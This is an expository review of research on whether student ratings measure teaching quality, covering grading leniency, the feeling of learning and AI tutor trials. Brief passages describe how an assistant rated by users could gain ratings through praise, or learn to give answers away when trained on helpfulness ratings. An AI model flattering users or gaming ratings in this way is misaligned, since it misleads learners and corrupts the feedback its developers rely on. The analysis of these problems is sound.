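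Later marks also depend on much that the first teacher did not teach. Random assignment spreads most of those influences evenly across teachers. Carrell and West tested this by checking whether later professors appeared to affect students' earlier calculus marks, which they could not have influenced, and found no such effect. At Bocconi, the later courses included subjects as far from mathematics as business law. When Braga and colleagues counted only courses in the same subject area, the new estimates of teacher effectiveness correlated positively with the original ones.

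### Exam results and the instructor's gender

Even when students are assigned to teachers at random, their ratings may not agree with their scores on the same course's exam. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, analysed 23,001 ratings by first-year students at a French university. Students enrolled in fixed bundles of three sections and could not choose individual instructors, so assignment was close to random. All sections of a course took the same final exam, and in five of the six courses the examiners did not know whose papers they were marking.

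Across 950 sections of those five courses, ratings and exam results had an average correlation of .04. Boring and colleagues tested whether chance could produce this by shuffling the exam averages among sections of the same course and year 100,000 times. About 9 per cent of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as high, which corresponds to a 95 per cent interval of roughly −.02 to .10. Only history had a clear positive correlation, at .16. But a professor also lectured to about 900 students at a time, so the section instructors may have had too little influence on exam results for even accurate ratings to correlate strongly with them.

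Male instructors received slightly higher ratings (a correlation of .09 between ratings and being male), although their students did no better in the exam and perhaps a little worse. The difference came mainly from male students' ratings. Ratings also correlated at .16 with the interim grades that students already knew. Boring and colleagues conclude that ratings depend more on gender and expected grades than on effectiveness. However, the correlation with gender (.09) is too close to the correlation with effectiveness (.04) to support a firm ranking, and interim grades may partly reflect what students had learned.

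Boring and colleagues also reanalysed an American experiment by MacNell and colleagues that held the teaching more nearly constant. Two assistants, a man and a woman, each taught one online section under their own name and one under the other's. Students who thought their assistant was a man gave overall ratings 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale, though this difference could be due to chance. They also rated the assistant's promptness 0.80 points higher, a difference less easily explained by chance, even though all four sections got their work back at the same time. Only 43 students gave ratings, but the promptness result shows how a rating of a specific, observable quality can depend on something other than that quality.

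### A contrary result from Texas

More recent evidence does not confirm the negative relation between student ratings and later marks. In the working paper *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, Warnick, Light and Yim (2025) estimated instructors' value added at 33 public universities in Texas, where students choose their instructors. They compared students who had taken similar courses and then took the same next course with different instructors.

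They tested this method at Purdue University in Indiana, which for a time assigned students to courses at random after taking their stated preferences into account. Its rankings of instructors correlated at .83 with rankings based on random assignment. Warnick and colleagues then compared value added with ratings at Texas Tech, one of the Texas universities. Instructors with higher ratings had slightly higher value added to students' marks in the next semester, but ratings did not correlate with value added to earnings six years after students entered college. Ratings correlated nearly twice as strongly with the average grade an instructor gave as with value added to later marks.

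| Study | Ratings and current results | Ratings and later results |
|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West, calculus | Rank correlation of .36 | Rank correlation of −.31 |
| Braga and colleagues, compulsory courses | Ratings 0.24 SD higher per SD of class effect | Ratings about 0.5 SD lower per SD of effectiveness |
| Boring and colleagues, first-year courses | Average correlation of .04 | Not measured |
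| Warnick and colleagues, Texas Tech | Not estimated as value added | Weakly positive for marks, none for earnings |

The Texas result covers a wider range of courses, but it uses a statistical adjustment instead of random assignment. Next-semester marks are also a less reliable measure of learning than marks in a fixed sequence of courses, because students can choose easy courses next, and their marks may then rise without further learning.

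However, a reversal may be unusually likely at the Academy and Bocconi. Researchers could compare teachers there because everyone took the same course and exam, and a common exam rewards teachers who coach for it. Both institutions are selective, and the main results come from a single calculus course at one and a single intake at the other. The trade-off may be weaker where students write essays on their own questions. The studies show that ratings can be poor guides to later learning, but not that highly rated teachers generally harm it.

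### Early and late criteria

The same rating can correlate positively with one measure of quality and negatively with another. If Carrell and West's rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, choosing the best-rated of 16 professors would raise value added in calculus by 0.64 standard deviations and lower it in later courses by 0.55. A university that checked its ratings only against the calculus exam would miss the later loss. An early measure, such as an exam, can therefore make a rating appear valid when both reward the same shortcut.

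Braga and colleagues suggest collecting ratings later, after students have had time to find out what was useful, much as people could rate an AI system's advice after learning how it turned out. They note that by then students may have forgotten the course or may want to punish a teacher for a low mark. Waiting may also make little difference, since in the study Kulik described, graduates' ratings of their courses agreed closely with the end-of-term ratings. Graduates may find it easier to remember whether they liked a teacher than to trace a later success or difficulty to one course.

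## Lenient grading and higher student ratings

Unlike the calculus professors at the Air Force Academy, most university teachers set and mark their own students' work, and students who expect higher grades tend to give higher ratings. Ancell and Wu (2017), in *Teaching, Learning, and Achievement*, quote a review in which Kenneth Feldman put the usual correlation at .10 to .30. Critics of ratings suspect a grading leniency effect, in which teachers get higher ratings because they give higher grades than the work deserves. Defenders answer that the students of good teachers learn more and deserve their grades. Cohen found that ratings tracked exam results more closely when students already knew their grades, which is consistent with either view.

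### Five explanations and their predictions

Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, looked for further patterns to distinguish the possible explanations. They tried out a new rating form at the University of Washington in 1993 and 1994. Instructors volunteered their courses, at least 200 each term. The standardised coefficient linking expected grades to ratings, which can be read like a correlation, averaged .45.

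Good teaching could raise both grades and ratings. Classes with better teachers would then have higher averages on both, but grades and ratings should be unrelated among students in the same class, because they all have the same teacher.

Motivation could also raise both grades and ratings, since motivated students earn better grades and may appreciate the teacher more. Greenwald and Gillmore distinguish a student's general motivation across courses from interest in a particular course. Both differ among students in the same class, but only interest in the particular course easily explains why students would give higher ratings to courses where they expect a better grade than they usually get.

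In the remaining explanations, grades influence ratings directly. Attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain events, would suggest that students may credit themselves for good grades and blame the teacher for bad ones. Or students may like a teacher who grades generously, much as people like someone who praises them, and reward the teacher with a high rating.

| Explanation | Grades and ratings correlate within a class | Grades relative to the student's own average matter more | Grades affect ratings of irrelevant features | Students work less in high-grading classes |
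|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teaching | No | No | No | No |
| General motivation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interest in the particular course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Credit and blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Repayment of lenient grading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Greenwald and Gillmore found all four patterns. Within classes, students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings. Students also reported how their expected grade compared with their average in other courses, and this comparison predicted ratings much better than the expected grade alone.

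The evidence for the third pattern comes from 66 courses in which students rated the legibility of the instructor's handwriting, the audibility of the instructor's voice and the classroom's teaching equipment. Within a class, students who expected better grades rated all three higher, although everyone was rating the same instructor and classroom. Seating wouldn't explain the higher equipment ratings, though it could explain the other two, since stronger students may sit nearer the front, where they can see and hear better.

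Finally, students reported working harder in classes where they expected lower grades. If high grades reflected more learning, and learning took work, students should have worked harder where they expected higher grades. Greenwald and Gillmore propose that strict graders make students work to avoid a very low grade. *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* (Stroebe, 2016) reports that Babcock later found the same relation in nearly 8,000 classes at the University of California, San Diego. Students there studied about an hour less per week when their expected grade was one point higher.

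### Objections to the Washington study

Kulik reports that experts on ratings found the analysis stimulating but unconvincing. They objected, among other things, that grades, workload and ratings all vary by subject and level, and that Greenwald and Gillmore should have controlled for those differences. Physics courses may have low grades, heavy workloads and modest ratings even if no physics teacher is strict by the standards of physics. A sample that mixes physics with literature would then show most of the expected pattern between classes even if no student rewarded a lenient teacher with higher ratings. Kulik adds that the relation between effort and lenient grading is small, and positive for some measures of effort.

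Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche objected that patterns within a class are irrelevant to differences in leniency between teachers. Greenwald and Gillmore replied, correctly, that the explanations still predict different patterns within classes. But those patterns show only that students' own grades affect their judgement. The handwriting result is also a problem for the leniency explanation. If generous grades made students kinder about handwriting, classes with higher grades should have rated it higher on average, but they did not. However, 66 courses may be too few to detect a small effect among real differences in handwriting.

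Stroebe, a social psychologist, doubts that students give high ratings in return for good grades, because ratings are anonymous. He thinks it more likely that students who get poor grades blame the teaching, and that some use their ratings to take revenge. Under either explanation, generous grading benefits a teacher's ratings.

Work by Johnson (2003), which Stroebe also reviews, makes good teaching look less plausible as the main explanation for the link between higher grades and higher ratings. Johnson found that students did worse in later courses if their prerequisite course had a higher average grade. If high grades mainly reflected good teaching, those students should have been better prepared.

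### Correcting ratings for grades

Greenwald and Gillmore estimated that a teacher whose grading went from one standard deviation below the university's average to one above it would rise by one standard deviation in the ratings, enough to go from the 31st percentile to the 69th. They proposed correcting ratings statistically for grades and class size. In a sample of 254 courses, the correction moved about a tenth of them by more than 30 percentile points.

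Whether such a correction helps depends on why grades and ratings correlate. Suppose teaching quality and leniency vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. At one university, grades depend only on leniency, and ratings equal quality plus half of leniency. Grades and ratings correlate at .45, and subtracting the part of the ratings that grades predict raises their validity from .89 to 1. At another university, ratings equal quality exactly, and grades equal leniency plus half of quality. The correlation is again .45, but the correction reduces validity from 1 to .89 because it lowers the ratings of teachers whose students earned good grades.

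Greenwald and Gillmore accepted that ratings carry information about teaching and wanted universities to keep them. McKeachie (1997), in *Student Ratings: The Validity of Use*, concluded that both sides of the dispute considered ratings valid and agreed that lenient grading could affect how high they were. They disagreed about whether to correct for this.

### Experiments that altered grades

A researcher can test whether lenient grading causes higher ratings by changing grades while keeping the teaching the same. Several psychologists did this in the 1970s, before most departments had ethics boards. Stroebe, who describes three of the experiments, thinks no board would now approve giving students false grades.

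Holmes (1972) studied an introductory psychology class that took four multiple-choice exams. After the third, he asked students what grade they expected. After the fourth, he told some students who had earned an A or a B that they had received one grade lower, and then had everyone rate the teaching on 19 questions. The disappointed students gave significantly lower ratings on five questions and somewhat lower ones on five more. Holmes left out students who had earned a C because he doubted they would believe a D.

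Vasta and Sarmiento (1979) applied a generous letter-grade scale to one large psychology section and a strict scale to another, although the two had similar average test scores. The generously graded section gave higher ratings on 16 of 18 questions about the course and 24 of 32 about the instructors. Such lopsided results would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if each question were an independent coin toss, but the same students answered all the questions, and any other difference between the two sections could have shifted most of the answers together.

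In a third experiment, Worthington and Wong (1979) gave students a practice test and randomly told them that their result was good, satisfactory or poor. Stroebe thinks the few significant results can't be trusted because Worthington and Wong made so many separate comparisons across 23 rating questions.

Marsh and Dunkin (1992), quoted by Ancell and Wu, call the effects in this research weak and inconsistent. They also suggest that students may have reacted to not getting the grade they expected. This is a serious objection to Holmes's experiment in particular. A student who earned an A but receives a B has reason to feel wronged, whereas a student whose teacher is known to be strict may have expected the B. The experiments make it plausible that grades affect ratings, but they don't provide a useful estimate of the effect in ordinary courses.

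### Wellesley College's cap on average grades

A policy change at Wellesley, a selective women's college, provides better evidence. From autumn 2004, Wellesley capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, or B+. Grades in most sciences and in economics were already below the cap, so only the other departments had to change. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared how the two groups of departments changed between 1998 and 2008. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a college-wide change in students' mood.

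Average grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others. Teachers gave far fewer As and more Bs, but the number of very low grades barely rose. Students' average rating of how strongly they would recommend their professors fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale.

| Outcome in affected departments | Before the cap | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight As | 29% | −14 points |
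| Average rating (1 to 4) | 3.41 | −0.11 |
| "Strongly recommend" | 61% | −5 points |
| "Neutral" | 10% | +2 points |
| "Do not recommend" | 5% | +2 points |

Wellesley gave prompt access to grades only to students who had submitted a rating, so few withheld their opinion. A change in who responded is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in ratings. The fall is also hard to attribute to worse teaching, since the policy concerned only grades.

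But students may have resented the policy and rated their professors lower because of it. Enrolment in the affected courses also fell by somewhat less than a fifth. Butcher and colleagues found no change in the entry test scores of the students who took them, but those students may have differed in how much they cared about grades. The researchers also didn't measure learning, so they couldn't tell whether the earlier grades had been too generous. Their result shows that grades influence ratings, which would be a problem even if the grades were deserved.

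The effect was also modest. Ratings fell by 0.11 points when grades fell by 0.17, or about 0.6 rating points per full grade point, but a teacher is unlikely to raise a class's average by a full point when most students already get As and Bs. A lower grade ceiling may have a larger effect. *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations* (Gorry, 2017) found that a ceiling of 2.8 significantly lowered ratings and led more students to withdraw.

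### Comparing teachers with themselves

Langbein (2008), in *Management by results*, tested the relation between grades and ratings without relying on a policy change, using four years of courses at American University in Washington, D.C. Her analysis included fixed effects for teachers and courses. These remove every stable difference between teachers and between courses, so a popular teacher or an easy subject cannot create the correlation. The remaining evidence comes from cases such as the same teacher's classes receiving higher grades in one term than in another.

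Both expected and actual grades still predicted ratings. A one-point increase in a class's average expected grade, for example from B to A, was associated with a rating nearly 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale. A one-point increase in the actual grade was associated with one about 0.1 points higher.

Fixed effects cannot remove differences that change from term to term. A teacher may have an unusually able class one year, or learn how to explain a difficult topic, and both grades and ratings would rise. Langbein's checks did not establish whether ratings partly reflected better learning or only easier content. Langbein does answer the objection about physics and literature, which the Washington study did not resolve.

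### How ratings can push grades up

If higher grades bring higher ratings, teachers whose promotion depends on ratings have a reason to grade generously. Once some do, stricter colleagues must either accept lower ratings than their peers or give higher grades too, and average grades rise again. Langbein calls this an "individually rational but socially destructive game" because no teacher gains by stopping alone.

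Stroebe points out that teachers can make a course easier without intending to. After a term of poor ratings, a teacher may spend more time on the topics students found hard and drop some others to make room. Grades and ratings both improve, so the teacher keeps the new syllabus. Even a mistaken belief that students reward generous grading could lead teachers to make their courses easier.

In a survey of 208 teachers at California State University, Fullerton, about two-thirds thought that stricter grading would lower their ratings, and nearly half said they covered less material than they used to. At the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, four years after the university introduced ratings, 38 per cent of the teachers who answered a survey said that in response to them they had made their courses easier, but 40 per cent said they had made the aims of their courses clearer.

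A department that needs students has a reason to grade generously even if nobody looks at its ratings, because higher grades can attract enrolments. After Cornell University began publishing median grades in 1998, the share of enrolments in courses with a median of A rose from 23.5 to 33.4 per cent.

The history of American grades only partly fits the argument. The average grade rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to 3.0 in 2006, and the share of colleges that used student ratings grew from 29 per cent in 1973 to 86 per cent in 1993. Stroebe considers ratings a major cause of this rise, and in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (2020) he again argues that they let students reward lenient teachers and punish strict ones. But by his own account, grades rose steeply in the 1960s and levelled off in the 1970s, just as ratings were spreading.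 Ratings may have contributed to the slower rise that began in the 1980s, but they can't explain the rise in the 1960s.

Comparing teachers whose jobs depend on ratings with teachers whose jobs do not would be more informative. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *What Can We Learn from Course Evaluations?*, a guide for teaching staff, reports grade inflation among instructors whose contract renewal depended on ratings, but only in one sentence. The evidence that grades affect ratings is considerably stronger than the evidence that ratings caused grades to rise nationally.

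A cap can interrupt the process because it binds all teachers at once. A college acting alone has a harder time keeping one, because its graduates compete with those of colleges that grade more generously. Wellesley's students worried about this competition. The college dropped its cap from autumn 2019 and instead asked departments to discuss their grading every year (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*).

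### Lenient graders and lenient raters

The grading leniency effect differs from rater leniency, which is one rater's habit of scoring everything higher than other raters do. A student who gives every teacher five out of five is a lenient rater, whatever grades those teachers give. If all students rate all teachers, that student raises every teacher's average equally and doesn't change their ranking. However, a teacher who gives everyone an A may get higher ratings from the whole class, even its harshest raters, so collecting more ratings from the same class won't remove the advantage.

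### When the effect can arise

The grading leniency effect can arise only if the person being rated also evaluates the rater, as teachers do when they grade students. The rater must also know or be able to guess that evaluation before giving the rating. Wellesley's students rated their teachers before seeing their final grades, but they had their marks from the term and knew about the grade cap. Finally, the person being rated must be able to give a favourable evaluation easily. Professors at the Air Force Academy could not easily do so because they marked jointly.

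When users ask an assistant what it thinks of their essay, it evaluates their work before they rate its answer. Like students who have been graded, they may then rate it higher for praise or lower for criticism, and a model can generate praise as easily as criticism. Annotators who compare two answers to a stranger's question don't have this reason to favor an answer, because neither one evaluates them.

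## Feeling of learning and measured learning, in lectures and with AI tutors

People are often wrong about how much they have just learned, so even raters with nothing to gain from a high score can misjudge an explanation. Rating forms commonly ask students how much they learned, and users of an AI assistant make a similar judgement when they mark an explanation as helpful. Several experiments have compared how much people felt they had learned with their test results.

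### Fluency and effort

Students often judge whether they understand a method by how easy the explanation was to follow, which psychologists call its fluency, when they could find out by closing the book and trying a new problem. When a physics teacher works out the forces on a ladder leaning against a wall, a student may agree with every line and still not know which force to draw first in the next problem, because recognising a correct step is easier than choosing one. Another student who spends ten minutes stuck on the ladder problem before the teacher explains it feels like they have failed, even if they have learned what to look for in the solution.

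In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2013), some people watched a video of a fluent lecturer, and others watched a lecturer who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. The second group expected to remember less but remembered just as much.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) connects such errors to the psychologists Bjork and Bjork's distinction between retrieval strength, which is how easily someone can recall something now, and storage strength, which is how firmly they have learned it. Students mistake retrieval strength for storage strength, so they choose comfortable study methods that don't produce lasting learning. Weak students may be especially poor judges of their own performance. In a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, the bottom quarter of students put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Some of that gap would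 appear even if everyone judged equally badly, because the lowest scorers have little room to guess too low.

The most famous demonstration that style can earn high ratings is also one of the weakest. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described a lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education, given by an actor introduced as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" who knew nothing about the subject. They had coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself and talking nonsense. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators in his audiences gave mostly favourable ratings. But the study had no comparison lecture with real content, did not test learning, and covered only one talk on an unfamiliar topic.

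Later researchers recorded lectures that varied the speaker's expressiveness and the amount of content separately, then had students rate them and take a test. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test results, while content affected test results more than ratings. An expressive lecturer can therefore get high ratings for a lecture with little content, although content still has some effect on ratings.

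### Lectures and active work at Harvard

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared a polished lecture with active work on the same material. In the twelfth week of an introductory physics course at Harvard, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group worked actively with instructor A while the other heard a lecture from instructor B. In the second, on fluids, instructor A lectured and instructor B ran the active class, so every student experienced both methods. They repeated the experiment in another semester. Across the two courses, 149 of the 157 students took part fully.

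Both groups received the same slides and handouts with sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then heard the same solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class time giving short explanations.

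At the end of each class, students filled in a short survey and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The survey asked how strongly they agreed that they had learned a great deal. It also asked about the instructor's effectiveness and whether they wanted all their physics courses taught this way. A researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives, and the instructors did not see them in advance.

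Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active work than after a lecture, but their reported learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. These differences would move an average student in the lecture from the 50th percentile up to the 68th on the test and down to the 29th in the feeling of having learned. Answers to every survey question favoured the lecture, for both topics.

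The design rules out several explanations that complicate studies of ordinary student ratings. Each student rated both methods, so neither ability nor a habit of giving high scores can explain the difference. The instructors also swapped methods, and who taught the class made little difference to either result. The test did not count towards students' grades, so grades could not have influenced the ratings.

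However, students took the test minutes after the class, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered a month later. The lectures were also unusual, because the researchers made them as smooth as they could and removed the questions and quizzes that normal classes in these courses included. The result shows how far the feeling of learning and measured learning can diverge between two well-executed methods, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary classes.

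The result compares the averages for the two methods, so it does not mean that the students who felt they had learned the most did worst on the test. Deslauriers and colleagues found that the more physics students had known at the start of the course, the more closely their feeling of learning followed their test score. This pattern fits the idea that beginners are poor judges of their own learning and rely on cues such as fluency, although the statistical evidence for the pattern was only moderate.

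The evidence that fluency itself raises the feeling of learning is suggestive. Students who thought the instructor was effective reported about half a standard deviation more learning, and once the researchers controlled for that opinion, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, students said that an effective instructor mainly meant one who was clear, organised and smooth. But students rated the instructor and their own learning on the same form within a minute or so, and a good general impression could have raised both ratings.

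The researchers also interviewed 17 students about the two classes. Fifteen found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and ten worried that their mistakes would not be corrected. None complained about working in groups. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed, however, that the article does not suggest students dislike active learning. On average, students in the active classes still felt they had learned something.

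In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining that fluency can mislead students about how much they have learned. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group, and students may have changed their minds because they got used to the method. A talk in favour of active learning might also improve students' opinion of it without making them better judges of what they had learned.

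### How general the reversal is

Other comparisons of active and passive teaching have had mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found the same tendency in whole courses. In courses with little group activity, 77 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 per cent in courses with a lot of it. The study did not assign teaching methods at random, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

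In the randomised crossover trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, by contrast, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions and preferred those sessions on all four survey questions. The researchers suggest that students who already have a degree and a year of medical training may judge their own learning better. If so, stronger students should also have judged their learning more accurately, but students' earlier academic performance made no difference to the preference. The subject matter may explain the contrast equally well.

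In two smaller studies, ratings did not reflect a gain in learning. *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format* compared lunchtime teaching sessions for hospital doctors in training. Those in the active series scored 11 percentage points higher on questions immediately afterwards. They found the sessions more engaging, but did not report a greater gain in knowledge on any topic. The test result is uncertain because only five people answered the questions after one of the lectures and four after another.

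*Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop, randomly assigned to tutorial groups. Students either took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, or heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. Those who took part showed greater knowledge and confidence, but did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction. With 39 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

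### GPT-4 tutors in a Turkish school

An AI tutor can help a student with today's exercise without teaching them well. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) defines learning as a lasting change that a person can use independently, and describes students who gave better feedback on each other's work with AI assistance but lost much of the advantage when the assistance stopped. The quality of a translation is the right criterion when someone needs one letter translated, but a tutor is better judged by how students do on a test without it.

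In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both how much students felt they had learned and how much they actually learned in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

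The classes differed only in the practice period. One group of classes used their notes and textbooks. A second used GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The school had already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar.

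| Score, from 0 to 1 | No AI | GPT Base, compared with no AI | GPT Tutor, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.28 | +0.14 (48% higher) | +0.36 (127% higher) |
| Exam without AI | 0.32 | −0.05 (17% lower) | No detectable difference |

The loss in the GPT Base group was about a fifth of a standard deviation. On the exam's scale, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.10. The most likely cause is that students let the chatbot do the work, as they often opened a conversation by asking for the answer or pasting in the question. GPT Base also gave correct answers only about half the time, but students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the types of problem it most often got wrong.

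After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. Students in the GPT Base group did worse than those without AI, but they did not rate their learning or performance detectably lower. Students in the GPT Tutor group did no better than those without AI but believed they had done better. They also found the practice period more useful than the other groups did.

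The first finding is uncertain, because the GPT Base group may have noticed part of their loss. Their perceived learning was 0.08 lower (95 per cent interval from about −0.24 to 0.08) on the statistical model's scale, where the unexplained variation in answers has a standard deviation of 1. There is better evidence that the GPT Tutor group believed they had done well in the exam, with an estimate of 0.13 (interval from 0.02 to 0.24).

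Students with either tutor were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help, about two minutes more with GPT Base and nearly four more with GPT Tutor. This may have been reasonable, because an assistant that raises practice scores by half would probably be worth two minutes in an exam, whether or not students had learned from it.

Students found the practice period more useful with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, and GPT Tutor also led to better exam results. A developer choosing between the two on students' ratings would therefore have picked the better tutor, even though GPT Tutor refused to give students answers. However, students overestimated the benefit of AI compared with working without it.

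Each class had only one kind of practice, so students had little basis for judging how they would have done with another. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students take a test and then estimate both their own score and the score they would have had in the opposite group. The difference can be compared with the measured effect. Adults can misjudge such effects even in their own profession. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had worked 19 per cent more slowly.

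### Tutors designed by university instructors

The largest trial so far found a gain in learning without a matching gain in satisfaction. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 instructors who taught about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. The instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors that asked questions, practice-problem generators and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would introduce the tools at once and which would wait a term. They then compared how each set of classes had changed from earlier terms.

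For learning, they accepted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. For satisfaction, they took the overall scores from each university's own anonymous course evaluations, the kind of student rating that promotion committees see.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results | +0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |
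| Engagement | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.20 |

The interval for satisfaction includes zero, so the result does not show that students liked the courses less, and they may have liked them slightly more. A rise in satisfaction one third as large as the rise in exam results would have been about 0.11, just above the top of the interval. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that satisfaction rose as much as learning, but it cannot exclude a weak positive relation between them.

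The size of the learning gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use. They had good reason for this rule but had not registered it in advance. Because of this and other exclusions, the exam and satisfaction results also come from partly different sets of classes.

Course evaluations showed no effect from the new tools, but a separate survey was much more favourable. Among the roughly 2,000 students with the tools who replied, 16 times as many said the tools had improved their experience as said they had worsened it. Students who reported an improvement also rated the whole course higher, giving it an average of 4.18 out of 5 for having learned a lot, compared with 3.35 among those who thought the tools had made it worse. But only 41 per cent of the students invited had answered, and the survey did not cover classes that were still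 waiting for the tools. Students who were happy with a course may also have praised both it and the tools without having learned more.

### Helpfulness ratings in a programming course

Universities rarely have exam results for each piece of advice a tutor gives, so they may turn to students' ratings of individual answers. Developers usually receive user feedback in this form too. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined such ratings in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a student's program failed a test, a GPT-4 tutor commented on it, and the student could rate the comment's helpfulness on a five-point scale. The data cover 10,235 submissions and about 3,900 ratings from two autumn terms, in which the course used different versions of the tutor.

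Another language model judged each comment on eight aspects of teaching quality, such as whether it located the mistake, offered guidance and avoided giving away the answer. The same model compared the student's program before and after the comment to estimate what share of the comment's sentences had influenced the revision and how often the student had applied them correctly.

Both measures of engagement predicted higher ratings. With the other measures held constant, the odds that students called a comment helpful were about 1.5 times as high if they used every sentence of it as if they used none, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 61 per cent. Guidance was the only aspect of teaching quality that clearly predicted higher ratings. Comments that identified the mistake received lower ratings, other things being equal, perhaps because students wanted to know what to do next.

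Niousha and colleagues conclude that perceived helpfulness is more strongly associated with engagement than with teaching quality. Individual measures support this, but the full sets of teaching and engagement measures both predicted helpfulness ratings very poorly. They scored 0.0048 and 0.0047 respectively, where 0 means no improvement over a model without predictors. The rating scale may also have created some of the link with engagement. Its top option was "helpful, all fixed", so students were partly rating whether the advice had worked.

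Advice can work without being good teaching. Students applied the earlier tutor's advice correctly 68 per cent of the time when it gave away an answer and 51 per cent of the time when it did not. For the later tutor, the figures were 79 and 53 per cent. The researchers suspect that students copied the answers. If students rated comments only by whether they fixed the program, a tutor trained on those ratings would learn to give answers away.

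However, the ratings do not clearly show that preference. Comments that withheld the answer received slightly lower ratings, but the difference could be due to chance. The later tutor, which almost never revealed answers, got higher ratings than the earlier one, but the two terms had different students. The study did not test learning, so it cannot show whether students gave better teaching higher ratings. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* argues that smooth conversation and immediate answers raise an AI tutor's ratings while reducing useful struggle. The Harvard experiment makes this plausible, but neither the Turkish trial nor the Berkeley data confirm it for AI tutors.

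### Reversed and insensitive ratings

The Harvard experiment is the only one of these in which students clearly gave higher ratings to the method that taught them less. In the 19-university trial, students learned more but their ratings did not reflect it. In the Turkish school, students with one tutor did not notice that they had learned less, and students with the other thought they had learned more when they had not. The difference matters for anyone who uses ratings to choose between methods or to train an assistant.

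When ratings favor the worse option, they do more harm as a developer collects more of them. With a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, a randomly chosen student from the Harvard lecture would report more learning than one from the active class about 65 times out of 100. If 75 students rated each class, the lecture would have the higher average more than 99 times out of 100. A reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score the lecture higher.

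When ratings are insensitive to teaching quality, training on them selects for whatever else affects the score, such as tone or convenience. Such ratings do not push towards worse teaching, but a real improvement in teaching may be lost because raters do not prefer it.

Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving students an early exam so they can gauge what they have learned. Taking the exam alone may not be enough. The Turkish students answered the survey after trying similar problems without AI, but they had not yet seen their marks.

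## One overall score or several: what a single question can measure

When a developer asks annotators "How good is this answer overall?", a single score must cover accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. Student rating forms often include a similar question about the teacher. Psychologists call this kind of question a single-item measure, and many have doubted that one question can measure anything well.

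### When one question is enough

Researchers usually measure an attitude by asking several questions and averaging the answers. A respondent may misread one question or take a word in an unusual sense, but these errors partly cancel out over five or ten questions. Several questions can also cover more of a broad concept. Fuchs and Diamantopoulos (2009) quote Wanous, Reichers and Hudy (1997) as saying that journal reviewers often considered a single question a "fatal error".

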